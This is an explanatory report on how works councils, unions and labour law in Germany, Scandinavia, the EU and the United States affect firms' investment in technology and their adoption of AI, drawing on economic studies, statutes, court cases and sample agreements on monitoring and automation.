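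But the average manufacturer employed more people, produced more and raised its prices, without losing profits. The economists attribute the difference to market power. Suppose a factory dominates its local labour market and pays €30 an hour to workers who each bring in €36. If a union raises pay to €33, the factory still earns €3 an hour from each worker, and more people want to work there. Many Norwegian manufacturers also sell specialised products, such as parts for ships, whose buyers will accept a higher price. The smallest manufacturers, which probably had less power over wages or prices, cut jobs.

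Dodini and colleagues also found higher value added per worker in manufacturing, but they measured it in money, so the higher prices may account for some or all of the increase. Jobs, output and prices are only indirect evidence about investment in technology. Still, the contrast fits the theory of hold-up, in which a firm that expects a large return from a machine can give up part of that return and still find the machine worth buying.

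### Worker seats on German boards

German supervisory boards often have to approve large projects, so worker directors might be able to hold up investment. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would start "eating it up" by turning the firm's assets into consumption. Firms would then struggle to raise capital, and the country's capital stock would shrink.

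Jäger and colleagues tested this prediction using the 1994 reform that ended the one-third rule for new stock corporations. Firms that had to keep the worker seats had roughly 55 to 80 percent more fixed assets per worker, a measure that includes buildings, equipment and patents. These estimates are very imprecise and are compatible with anything from almost no effect to more than a doubling, but not with a large fall. Value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher, well within the margin of error.

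The economists also used the reform to test whether board seats help workers capture a larger share of the return on investment, the first step in the hold-up argument. They found no sign of this. Firms whose value added per worker was 10 percent higher paid workers about 0.7 percent more, with or without worker directors. Owners therefore had little reason to invest less. However, workers held only a third of the seats, so the result may not apply where workers can block a project.

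The extra capital could also have been wasteful if managers and worker directors both wanted a bigger company at the owners' expense. Jäger and colleagues found no evidence of lower profitability, but they had no data on dividends.

### Representatives in the workplace

Works councils and workplace union bodies are more directly involved than company boards in decisions about particular machines and software. Belloc and colleagues compared establishments with and without these bodies in the 2019 European Company Survey, which covers workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had one. Managers at more than 20,000 establishments reported whether their workplace used robots and whether it used data analytics to improve production or services.

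| | Robots | Data analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all establishments using the technology | 7% | 45% |
| Gap between establishments with and without representation, adjusting for country and industry | +7.0 points | +15.0 points |
| Gap after also adjusting for size, age, workforce, market conditions and the manager who answered | +1.4 points | +3.8 points |

The extra adjustments removed most of the initial gap, mainly because larger establishments are more likely to have both representatives and advanced technology. The remaining gap is small for data analytics but fairly large for robots, relative to how few establishments use them. The survey was taken at only one point in time, so better management could explain the remaining gap, or workers might have organised because robots were arriving.

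In the study, establishments where managers said representatives had at least moderate influence over training were compared with establishments that had no representation. Use of robots was 2.9 points higher in the first group, and use of data analytics was 8 points higher. Where representatives had little or no influence over training, neither difference was statistically significant. The association between representation and technology use also largely disappeared once the economists accounted for regular meetings and other ways of sharing information. Representatives may therefore help firms adopt technology by getting workers trained and informed, though managers who consult workers about training may simply be more modern in other ways.

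The same association might also arise because representatives make workers more expensive or harder to dismiss, so employers replace workers with machines. Or employers might automate to weaken a troublesome workforce. Presidente (2020) found more robots in industries and countries with more past strikes. Belloc and colleagues found little support for either explanation. Past strikes did not account for the association, and establishments that had cut staff were less likely to use robots, whether or not they had representation. But the survey contained no wage data, so the researchers could test only indirectly whether representation makes labour more expensive.

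### The Italian threshold

To get closer to cause and effect, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that obliges employers with more than 15 employees to accept a workplace union body if workers ask for one. They compared about 2,400 firms within five employees of that threshold. Firms just above it were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have representation and 5.7 points more likely to have invested between 2015 and 2017 in advanced digital tools, such as big data analytics or cybersecurity. Investment in robots, which few firms of that size buy, did not clearly differ. Firms above the threshold also trained a larger share of their employees, and employment did not noticeably change.

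The estimated effect on digital tools is suspiciously large. If representation caused the whole difference, dividing 5.7 by 9.3 implies that it raised the chance of investing by about 61 percentage points in firms that had it because of the threshold. Leaving out firms right at the threshold still implies an effect of about 32 points, far more than the 3.8-point gap in the European survey. Italian rules on dismissals and short-time work also change at 15 employees, and the economists checked for their influence but could not rule it out.

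The estimate also depends on the model of firm size. In a model that allowed investment to rise or fall steadily with size on each side of the threshold, the effect on digital tools shrank to one point and was no longer significant. The Italian evidence therefore gives no reason to think that representation reduces investment, but it is weak evidence that representation increases it.

### A negative result from Germany

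Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found evidence for the opposite view. They used a 2016 survey that asked German establishments to rate their digital equipment from 1 to 10 compared with others in their sector. Among otherwise similar establishments that saw potential in the technology, those with works councils averaged 5.8 and those without averaged 6.1. The gap remained when the researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike. But there was almost no difference among establishments with more than 500 employees.

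They also found signs that works councils favour technology that relieves workers of heavy labour. Among establishments where every worker had a physically demanding job, those with councils rated their equipment slightly higher than those without, at 5.7 compared with 5.6. This reversal is weak evidence, because it was only marginally significant and was no longer statistically significant after reweighting.

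The negative result does not necessarily contradict the European one. Belloc and colleagues looked at whether an establishment used a technology at all, while the German survey used ratings of how well equipped it was compared with its competitors. Works councils could make a firm more likely to adopt a technology but limit how much it adopts. The German ratings are also subjective, and the survey again covered only one point in time. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) found that German works councils did not reduce robot adoption.

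### Who sets the pay

Hold-up may depend on who negotiates wages, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *Management Practices, Worker Commitment, and Workplace Representation* (Addison and Teixeira, 2020) explains that German works councils cannot strike and can formally bargain over wages only if a regional or sectoral agreement allows it. This is close to the arrangement Freeman and Lazear thought most suitable, in which a council has little power to claim the extra return from a machine.

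Consistent with this, Belloc and colleagues found that workplaces with worker representation used more robots and data analytics in industries and countries where pay was bargained largely above the workplace. They found no such association where workplaces set more of their own pay. This suggests that separating pay from the introduction of technology helps, though it doesn't show that representation reduces investment where workplaces have more control over pay.

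The separation may be incomplete, since a council can still trade its consent for money. Representation also does not guarantee better results, because a firm can buy more technology and still not profit from it. In a 2013 European survey, Addison and Teixeira could not reject the hypothesis that establishments without representation did better on finances and productivity.

### What kind of technology

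The amount of technology firms buy is also a poor guide to whether workers would welcome it. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 21,000 European establishments, found that those with worker representation were more likely to use data analytics to monitor employees' performance. It also found a positive effect of representation around legal size thresholds, which makes it less likely that the link arose only because workers organised in response to monitoring.

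This may seem odd, since many workers dislike being monitored. The economists explain it with a model in which monitoring helps the employer detect slacking and provides information that can improve production, but also costs money and can make workers resentful and less committed. Representatives add to the cost by negotiating over the system, and they make it less useful to the employer by restricting what managers may do with the data. But those restrictions can also reduce workers' resentment, and if they reduce it enough, the employer will be more willing to invest.

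For example, the insurer might want to record how long clerks spend on each claim. If clerks fear that their supervisor will use the times to discipline them, they may rush difficult claims. An agreement that allows only team averages would give the supervisor less information, but the figures might be more accurate. The survey does not show whether representatives won such limits, so more monitoring could also mean they failed to stop it.

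### Evidence on AI adoption

There is not yet a comparable estimate of how representation affects AI adoption, though the Oxford Internet Institute project aims to provide one. The German survey at least shows that firms with works councils are adopting AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that the share using it in regular operations rose from 50 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025, with another 12 percent running pilots.

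Part of that increase may come from a change in the sample. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, use of AI in IT, including pilots, rose only from 45 to 49 percent, though use in research and development rose from 30 to 41 percent. The survey also cannot show whether firms without a works council moved faster.

More companies also have a specific AI agreement with their works council. The number rose from four to 31, and from two to 12 among the companies surveyed twice. An agreement reached before the company buys the technology could protect the employer from later demands and the workers from broken promises. But AI products change quickly, so an agreement that lists approved functions may need renegotiating with every major update, while one that sets out how to divide the savings could stay in force when the software changes.

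## Works councils and statutory rights over workplace technology

An agreement signed before a purchase can protect both the employer and the workers, but an employer that has already chosen its software may not want to wait for one. German law requires the employer to wait for an agreement on some questions. The staff of any establishment with at least five employees can elect a works council, and the Works Constitution Act gives the council different rights at different stages of a technology project. The Act's official English text mentions artificial intelligence in three places, all of which parliament added in 2021.

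### One AI system in a German office

Suppose the insurer's claims office is in Germany, forms an establishment of its own and has a works council. Section 90 of the Act requires the insurer to tell the council about new working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to hand over the documents while it is still planning the assistant. The insurer must then consult the council early enough for suggestions and objections to affect the plans. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees also have a finance committee, and the council appoints its members. The committee meets monthly and has a right to hear about investment programmes, rationalisation plans and new working methods, so the council may learn of the assistant before anyone contacts a vendor. The council can also propose alternatives to job cuts, such as retraining or different working hours, and the insurer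 must discuss them, but none of these rights allows the council to stop the purchase.

The council may need technical help to judge the product. Normally it can call in an outside expert at the company's expense only if its duties require one. Since 2021 the Act has deemed an expert necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the company still have to agree on the details, so they can dispute the fee or whether the product is AI.

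The council's strongest right applies when the insurer wants to switch the assistant on. Section 87 requires joint decisions on "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. *Can the works council act as an employer?*, by the law firm Noerr, explains that the Federal Labour Court has long held that a device need only be suitable for monitoring. Another law firm, Freshfields, adds that the employer's intentions are irrelevant. The assistant would record who handled each claim and when, so it would almost certainly need the council's consent even if no supervisor ever opened the log. The court regards the council's right as a right of defence against surveillance. A council's greatest power over AI therefore concerns data on employees, although the clerks may worry more about their jobs.

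This right may belong to a central council rather than the clerks' own. SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, describes a dispute in which one branch's council asked for a ban on a headset system. The Federal Labour Court ruled that the local council was not responsible for the system because it necessarily concerned more than one site. If the insurer used one assistant in all its offices, a central council would probably negotiate for the clerks, even though its members had never done their work.

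If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and choose an independent chair together. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and a second is held. The committee's decision replaces the agreement, and the employer pays for the proceedings. The council can't block the assistant permanently if the committee accepts a compromise. But the Act requires the committee only to act without delay and sets no deadline, and the insurer loses the savings from the assistant until the committee decides.

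The same committee can settle disputes about retraining if introducing the assistant means the clerks no longer have the skills they need for their jobs. The employer also needs the council's consent for general criteria for assessing staff, and for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, even if AI helped to draft them.

Further rules apply if the insurer plans to cut twenty jobs. Companies with more than 20 employees must consult the council on changes that could seriously harm a large part of the staff, including "entirely new work methods". The two sides negotiate a reconciliation of interests, which settles whether and how the change goes ahead, and a social compensation plan, which settles what the affected workers receive. The conciliation committee can impose only the compensation plan, so the insurer can cut the jobs against the council's wishes but may have to compensate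 the workers. If it goes ahead without trying to reach a reconciliation, the dismissed clerks can sue for indemnities.

If the change consists only of staff cuts, the committee can impose a plan on an office of 100 people when at least 20 of them lose their jobs. Clerks who sign termination agreements at the employer's prompting count towards the 20. An insurer that cut 19 jobs might avoid a compulsory plan, but the council could argue that the assistant is itself a new work method, in which case the threshold does not apply.

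The insurer also has to consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council has a week to object, for example because the clerk could do another job after reasonable retraining. If it objects and the clerk sues, she can usually keep working until the court decides.

| Stage | What the council can do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the assistant | See the documents and give its views | The employer decides |
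| Switching it on | Give or withhold consent | The conciliation committee decides |
| Retraining the clerks | Share in the decision | The conciliation committee decides |
| Cutting jobs | Negotiate over whether and how | The employer decides, after trying to agree |
| Compensating those affected | Negotiate a social plan | The conciliation committee decides, if the cuts are large enough |
| Dismissing a particular clerk | Object within a week | The employer can dismiss, and the clerk can sue |

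The council therefore has the least power over the first two of the insurer's four decisions, whether to adopt an assistant and which one to buy.

Workers without a works council have almost none of these rights, and management by software can make it harder to elect one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*, regional labour courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg have ruled that workers can't elect a council at a site with no human management, even if an app or AI system gives them instructions. A delivery company could therefore avoid local councils by running its depots entirely with software, the technology its workers most want to influence.

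### What a works agreement on AI contains

When the council and the employer agree, they usually sign a works agreement, a written contract that applies directly to everyone it covers. An employee can't give up her rights under it unless the council consents. The agreement can't set pay that unions normally negotiate. Either side can end it with three months' notice unless they have agreed otherwise, but its rules on matters the conciliation committee can decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. For example, an insurer that had agreed not to rank clerks by speed could not start doing so just by cancelling the agreement.

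The best-documented agreements come from Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former state telephone company. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, report that the company's management consults the works council before buying new technology. A joint committee then judges the risk to employees and decides whether the two sides need to negotiate formally. Managers can see performance figures only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own figures and may share them with a team leader, who may not ask for them. The company may not use AI to analyse employees' emotions, and a human has to make any significant personnel decision.

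In October 2022 management and the council added what they called an AI Manifesto. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, describe the five levels of risk that the council uses to apply it:

| Level | Example of the risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no harm to employees | The existing IT agreement is enough |
| 2 | Less freedom for employees to decide | Management explains the system and assesses its risks |
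| 3 and 4 | Sensors that record what employees do | The system needs approval in advance, or the company may not use it |
| 5 | Monitoring that affects pay | The council rejects it unless the company can rule out those functions |

In the claims office, drafting letters might be level 1 and proposing payouts level 2. Ranking clerks by speed to set their bonuses would be level 5. For each new system, the company and the council draw up a profile of what it does. If the profile raises no problem, they close it without negotiating. Otherwise they renegotiate only the parts of the IT agreement that the system affects. This partly addresses the problem that AI products change faster than the agreements about them.

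IBM Germany has had a similar agreement since 2020. It allows AI to suggest training, provided that only the employee and her direct supervisor see the suggestion. It also calls for more oversight of AI in career planning and bans automated personnel decisions that no human checks. A joint ethics council hears employees' complaints about AI tools and can correct the tools' recommendations. An agreement at Amazon's Alexa business, which followed a dispute before an arbitration board, bars managers from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss people.

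Agreements can also cover more than monitoring. Doellgast and colleagues cite a study of a German logistics company whose works council won a promise that management would not use new warehouse software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. The council probably could not have forced the company to promise this, but its right to withhold consent to the software may have helped.

Advice to employers on drafting these agreements resembles what Telekom and IBM have done. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, recommends regulating kinds of use, such as recruitment or performance evaluation, instead of named products that the company will replace within 18 months. Major changes would require new talks, while minor updates would require only a notice and time for the council to review them. He also suggests specific rules for human oversight, such as requiring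 managers who accept an AI system's performance rating without changing it to write down why.

### Sweden and Norway

Swedish workers exercise most of their rights over technology through unions, not works councils. The Co-Determination Act of 1976 requires an employer to negotiate with the union before significantly changing its operations or working conditions. Unionen, a white-collar union, told Doellgast and colleagues that these negotiations have to start well before the change, so a union can influence an AI system before the employer introduces it. In that respect the Swedish duty is stronger than the German duty to consult on plans. But if the talks fail, the Swedish employer can generally go ahead, whereas a German employer that needs consent must persuade a conciliation committee. According to Unionen, the main difficulty is local representatives' ability to use the law.

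The mining company Boliden wanted to track people underground by wifi, which is useful in an accident but would also let managers see where everyone was all day. The company and its unions agreed to give each miner an anonymous number. Only an emergency procedure can reveal the name behind it, and a union representative has to enter a password.

Norwegian law requires employers to discuss monitoring measures with employees' elected representatives as early as possible, but not to obtain their consent. When a union at a large telecommunications company there objected to video monitoring in call centres, it therefore had to turn to the data protection authority, which found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy. Management and the unions then returned to more cooperative talks, and a joint taskforce placed limits on using AI speech analysis to identify individual performance. Virginia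 Doellgast, who studied the case, told Greco (2023) that legal rights are crucial to giving workers a say, but that countries can achieve this in different ways.

### What EU law adds

EU law sets a minimum for countries with weaker national rights. The 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees covers either companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, whichever each country chooses. Employers must consult representatives, with the aim of reaching agreement, on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Introducing a software assistant that changed how a whole claims office was organised would usually count as such a decision.

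The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists the workplace systems that count as high-risk, including tools for recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal. The list would cover a system that assigned claims to clerks or scored their work, but not one that only drafted letters.

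This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers only to inform workers, and it belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) is therefore wrong to cite it as one reason the duty to consult workers is already binding, but it is right that national consultation laws still apply.

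The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who find work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially.

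Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany missed the deadline. A month before it, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) wrote in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, was still asking the government for a draft bill. The Bundesrat also suggested making food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly instead of through subcontractors.

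| EU rule | What workers gain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 consultation directive | Information and consultation on major changes to work | In force |
| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition at work | Protection from such systems, with medical and safety exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, duty to inform | Notice before the employer uses a high-risk system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
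| Platform Work Directive | Information, human review and consultation | Deadline passed, but only four countries met it |

The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* also mentions guidance on algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work), but guidance does not bind employers.

### How often German councils take part

The Weizenbaum Institute's German survey is the best source on how employers and councils use these rights. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They also interviewed council members, mostly chairs, at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

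Only 35 percent of councils had a say in planning new technology, which falls well short of what the law requires. The share was 53 percent for introducing the technology and 44 percent for monitoring its use. None of these figures had changed significantly since 2024. They concern new technology in general, although Brenscheidt presents the 53 percent as the share of councils "that introduce AI in the workplace".

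Employers may leave works councils out of planning because the penalty is small. The fine for failing to inform a council properly is at most €10,000, which is little compared with the price of a large software project. But if an employer introduces a monitoring system without the required consent, a court can order it to stop using the system. Councils may therefore be more involved in a system's introduction, where the law gives them more power, than in its planning. Lack of time or knowledge could also keep them out of planning.

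Councils were better prepared for AI in 2025 than a year earlier, though many were still not well prepared:

| Councils reporting that... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| they had enough opportunities for training on AI | 42% | 57% |
| they had taken no steps to build their own expertise | 70% | 51% |
| they had used their right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |

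Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think the AI Act's training requirements and public debate about AI may explain the better information and training. Councils thought their access to outside advice had become worse, possibly because they now need advice about particular systems instead of general introductions. Councils also talked to employees more, and in 2025, 45 percent had discussed AI with them as part of a specific software project.

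Agreements specifically about AI became more common but remained unusual. The number of companies with one rose from four to 31, so about 13 percent of the 233 councils interviewed in 2025 had one. Among the companies surveyed twice, the number with agreements on the use of IT systems in general rose from 17 to 23, while the number with agreements on how to introduce new technology stayed at 29. Many councils therefore seem to deal with AI under older IT rules, or under none.

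The share of managers who rated employees' acceptance of AI as high or very high also rose, from 15 to 25 percent, and among council members it rose from 28 to 40 percent. Acceptance was greater in information technology, technical services and finance than in manufacturing, retail and logistics, and greater where more employees had degrees. In the 2024 survey, acceptance tended to be higher where councils and employees were more involved. But managers who consult their staff may also be better at choosing software that people like.

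Over the two years combined, 76 percent of managers thought AI raised productivity, compared with 62 percent of council members. About a third of each group saw a slight fall in employment, and most of the rest saw no effect. Using a different survey of works councils, Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong (2026) report a slight increase in jobs after two years.

According to the managers, more companies had used productivity gains to improve products than to cut staff. The survey can show how councils and managers deal with AI, but not what difference the councils make, because every company surveyed had one. Managers at companies without councils might have given the same answers.

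### What gives a council influence

The same Act covers every German company, so it can't explain why some works councils shape AI systems while others only react to them. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) examines this question by comparing works councils' efforts to influence AI in three German information and communications technology companies. The case studies by Haipeter and colleagues and by Doellgast and colleagues suggest some answers.

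At Telekom, nearly 80 percent of the workforce belong to a union, and the company has a long tradition of cooperation dating from its time in public ownership. Its group works council has 27 members and an IT committee whose members get continuous training at the company's expense. Telekom also develops AI itself, so the council can raise problems with people who can change the product. Haipeter and colleagues expect councils to have much less influence where a company buys its AI from an outside vendor. This is common, since 61 percent of companies in the Weizenbaum survey worked closely with specialised software firms on AI. The insurer's council would be in the same position.

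Size and union support alone are not enough. Siemens is also very large, and experts from the metalworkers' union IG Metall advised its council. By 2023 the council had obtained guidelines on data protection and ethics, and "AI cards" that explain what each application does and how it might affect jobs. But it had no general agreement on AI, and it still acted only after the company introduced a system. IBM's council had reached its agreement three years earlier, after joint workshops where council members, personnel staff and the company's own specialists learned how the technology worked. A shared understanding of the product may therefore matter as much as bargaining strength.

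Smaller companies' councils often lack the time and expertise to do more than limit the harm from new technology. IG Metall tried to help with a project called Arbeit 2020, in which consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops at each of nearly 100 companies. Workers and councils mapped the digital technology in their workplace, identified the problems and took them to management. Even with this help, only about one company in five reached an agreement. The agreements, about 20 in all, mostly gave councils a right to take part in later projects.

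Knowledge also matters after a company installs a system. At the logistics company whose council protected jobs and targets, workers had no continuing part in running the software. The researchers attribute this to management knowing much more about the system than workers did.

Doellgast and colleagues argue that workers' influence also depends on whether their employer can have the work done outside its own workforce. If the insurer can easily move its claims work to a contractor without a council, the clerks' council has less bargaining power, whatever rights the Act gives it.

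These explanations are based on a few companies, some of which the researchers chose because their councils were unusually active. Much of the evidence also comes from the councils themselves. Council members at Telekom and IBM thought the agreements had improved health and safety and made employees more positive about AI, but neither study measured this independently. Telekom's council members also said they rarely used their veto, and often only after a misunderstanding. This may be because managers deal with the council's concerns in advance or because the council asks for little, though Telekom's detailed rules make the first explanation more likely.

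### What employers object to

Employers often complain that the consent rule covers too much software. The law firm network Ius Laboris estimates that 80 percent of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour, and argues that requiring consent for all of them harms German companies' competitiveness. The law firm Luther complains that the case law is too rigid and that some councils obstruct software on principle. Lawyers who advise employers probably see the worst disputes, because companies that settle quickly need them less. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how common obstruction is.

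The complaint that the rule is too broad is stronger, because a log showing who last edited a document can require the same consent as a system that scores every clerk. But a rule based on the employer's intentions would be easy to get round. The insurer could introduce a log for security reasons and start using it to judge clerks a year later, when changing the software would be expensive. Telekom keeps the broad rule but spends less time on harmless systems. Haipeter and colleagues report that management also benefits because it can introduce new technology faster. A small company without a general agreement may still have to negotiate over each product.

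Brenscheidt mainly complains that deployment can stall if every retrained model needs new talks. He also warns that when several departments negotiate separately, the council will take the strictest terms any of them offered and apply them everywhere, so he advises companies to send a single team. He acknowledges that councils often receive only general descriptions of a system, and that employers themselves may not know how a vendor's product reaches its results. He recommends involving labour relations staff before the company decides to buy anything. He writes that companies that brief their councils on AI before a specific product comes up report shorter negotiations.

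## Collective bargaining over technology

American workers have no works councils, so an insurer with a non-union claims office in Ohio could install an AI assistant without telling the clerks first. If the clerks had a union, they could bargain over some of the consequences. A strong union can even win terms that a German works council has no legal power to demand, such as a ban on certain machines. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and what those workers get depends heavily on how much a strike would cost their employer.

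### What American employers must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires private employers to bargain with their workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The employer must negotiate in good faith on these mandatory subjects, and the union can strike over them. Either side may decline to discuss other lawful subjects.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether a decision to automate is a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *Fibreboard* (1964), it ruled that a manufacturer should have bargained before replacing its unionised maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that the ruling created no duty to bargain over investment in labour-saving machinery, which he placed at "the core of entrepreneurial control". In *First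 National Maintenance* (1981), the Court ruled that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business purely for economic reasons, but it expressly took no view on automation.

The Ohio insurer could therefore argue that buying the assistant is an investment decision for management alone. The union could best reply that a vendor whose software settles claims resembles the contractor in *Fibreboard*, since the same work continues in the same office without the clerks. The union's argument is stronger if the insurer pays the vendor for each settled claim than if it buys a tool for the clerks to use.

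Even if the insurer wins that argument, it must bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, transfers and who is laid off first. The Court requires this bargaining to take place at a meaningful time, normally before the cuts. But the union's position is weak by then, because the insurer has already chosen the software and calculated the savings.

American unions, like German works councils, have firmer rights over surveillance than over the purchase of a machine that could eliminate jobs. In a 1997 case involving Colgate-Palmolive, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras in the workplace. A log of how long each clerk spends on a claim raises a similar issue if supervisors use it for discipline.

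German and American rules differ on what happens when talks fail. A German employer that needs its works council's consent must go to a conciliation committee. An American employer that has bargained in good faith to a genuine deadlock can generally put its final offer into effect, and the union's remaining option is to strike. Many American contracts also contain a management-rights clause, in which the union has already agreed to let the employer change methods or equipment.

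### Committees without a union

A non-union employer that wants to consult its workers faces a different legal problem. The 1935 Act forbids employers to dominate or support a "labor organization", a term it defines broadly enough to include an employee committee that deals with the employer over pay, hours or working conditions. Congress was targeting the company-run councils that many employers had used in the 1920s and 1930s to keep unions out.

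The leading modern case, *Electromation* (1992), concerned an Indiana maker of electrical parts. After workers complained about changes to pay and attendance rules, the company set up "action committees" of employees and managers to propose solutions. It decided each committee's topic and size. The Labor Board ruled that the committees were unlawful labour organisations. In 1996 Congress passed a bill that would have given employers more freedom to set up such committees, but President Clinton vetoed it.

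The remaining distinctions are rather odd. The insurer could hold a brainstorming session where each clerk offers ideas about the assistant, or let a team of clerks decide how to check draft letters. It would run a much greater legal risk if it set up a standing committee that proposed new claim quotas and waited for management's answer, although works councils do much the same. The usual penalty is an order to disband the committee, and the Board acts only if someone files a charge, so many employers probably run committees that would fail the test.

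The ban has a reasonable purpose, since a committee that management controls may discourage workers from organising a union. But it also makes it hard for workers without a union to get the next best form of representation, even from a willing employer.

### Bills for workers who have no union

Legislators have tried to give every worker some of what unions negotiate. The federal No Robot Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and required human oversight. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. It will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

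California's legislature passed its own version, the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025. It would have required notice of automated decision systems and stopped employers from relying on them alone to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice rules would cover even innocuous tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. None of these measures would give workers a vote on buying the software, so they would replace only the weaker clauses in a union contract.

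### What the clauses do

Union contracts deal with technology in many ways, and the clauses differ most in what they leave to the employer. Applied to the insurer's AI assistant, the main types would work like this:

| Clause | What the insurer would have to do | What it could still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell the union before installing the assistant | Whether to install it |
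| Joint committee | Discuss the assistant with union members | Usually, what to do after the discussion |
| Limits on monitoring | Record no keystrokes, or ignore them in appraisals | What work the assistant does |
| Human review | Have a person check any penalty the software proposes | Who checks it, and how carefully |
| Retraining | Train displaced clerks for other jobs | How many such jobs there are |
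| Job guarantee | Keep the current clerks while the contract lasts | Whether to replace clerks who leave |
| Right to refuse | Get the union's agreement first | Nothing about its use, until the union agrees |

TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), a guide by an American advocacy group, gives examples of most of these. A contract for Google Help workers employed through Accenture prohibits software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. In 2023, Las Vegas casino workers in the Culinary Workers Union won training for the jobs that new technology creates and severance pay for anyone whose role it replaces. One NewsGuild contract prohibits job cuts due to AI. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS reserves new or modified jobs for union members when technology changes the work, which protects the union's share of the jobs but not the number of jobs.

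The most powerful clause gives a union the right to refuse new technology. The Transport Workers Union has one at the Central Ohio Transit Authority, where management needs the union's consent before introducing autonomous vehicles. But the authority is a public body, so it answers to taxpayers rather than shareholders, and its labour relations fall under state law rather than the 1935 Act. A private insurer with competitors would probably fight much harder against such a clause.

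Partnership is another approach. TechEquity reports that at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, unions help design, introduce and later modify technology through joint bodies, and that workers have economic security protections and training programmes. This combination resembles the full bundle of practices in the steel mills.

### How many union members have such clauses

The best national figures come from a survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025, reported in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The survey covered six kinds of clause on tracking workers electronically and using the data to manage them, but not job guarantees, retraining or a right to refuse, so it addresses only part of the table above.

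About 38 percent of members reported at least one clause, about 20 percent reported none, and 42 percent did not know whether their contract had any. Among members who gave a definite answer, roughly two in three said they had some protection. The true share among all members could be well above or below 38 percent, depending on the contracts of those who did not know.

Notice was the most common clause, reported by 23 percent of all members, followed by an explanation of how the employer will use the data, at 18 percent. Only 12 percent reported a right to correct the data. In the United States, only 7 percent of employed respondents to *New Polling*, a survey commissioned by the AFL-CIO union federation, said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring them.

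The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* breaks the clauses down by the age of the contract, for the 985 members who remembered when their union had last negotiated:

| Clause | All 985 | Contract from 2021 or earlier | Contract from 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before tracking begins | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Explanation of how the employer will use the data | 17% | 25% | 18% |
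| Right to dispute decisions based on the data | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Limits on what the employer collects | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Access to one's own data | 13% | 17% | 14% |
| Right to correct the data | 12% | 17% | 14% |

The oldest contracts seem to have the most protection, which is surprising because AI has become far more prominent since 2021. Some of these clauses may be real, since unions have bargained over electronic monitoring for decades. But members may also misremember an old contract or assume that it protects them, and the survey did not check their answers against the contracts.

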